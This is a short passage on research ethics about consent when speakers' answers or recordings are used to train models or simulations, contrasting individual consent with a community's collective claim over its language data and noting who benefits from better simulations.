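Professional rules deal mainly with individual consent. Courtright advises researchers to tell participants if their answers may go into a model or simulation, and to think carefully before using older data whose consent terms don't cover this. A community's claim goes beyond individual consent, because speakers could each agree to share recordings or texts that the community regards as belonging to all its members. Speakers may also disagree, and some may want better tools in their language more than control over the data.

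If a community refuses to share data, models trained on little of its text will probably simulate its members poorly. But a better simulation may benefit them little if its main users are companies studying them as customers. Researchers can still learn their opinions by surveying them on terms the community accepts.
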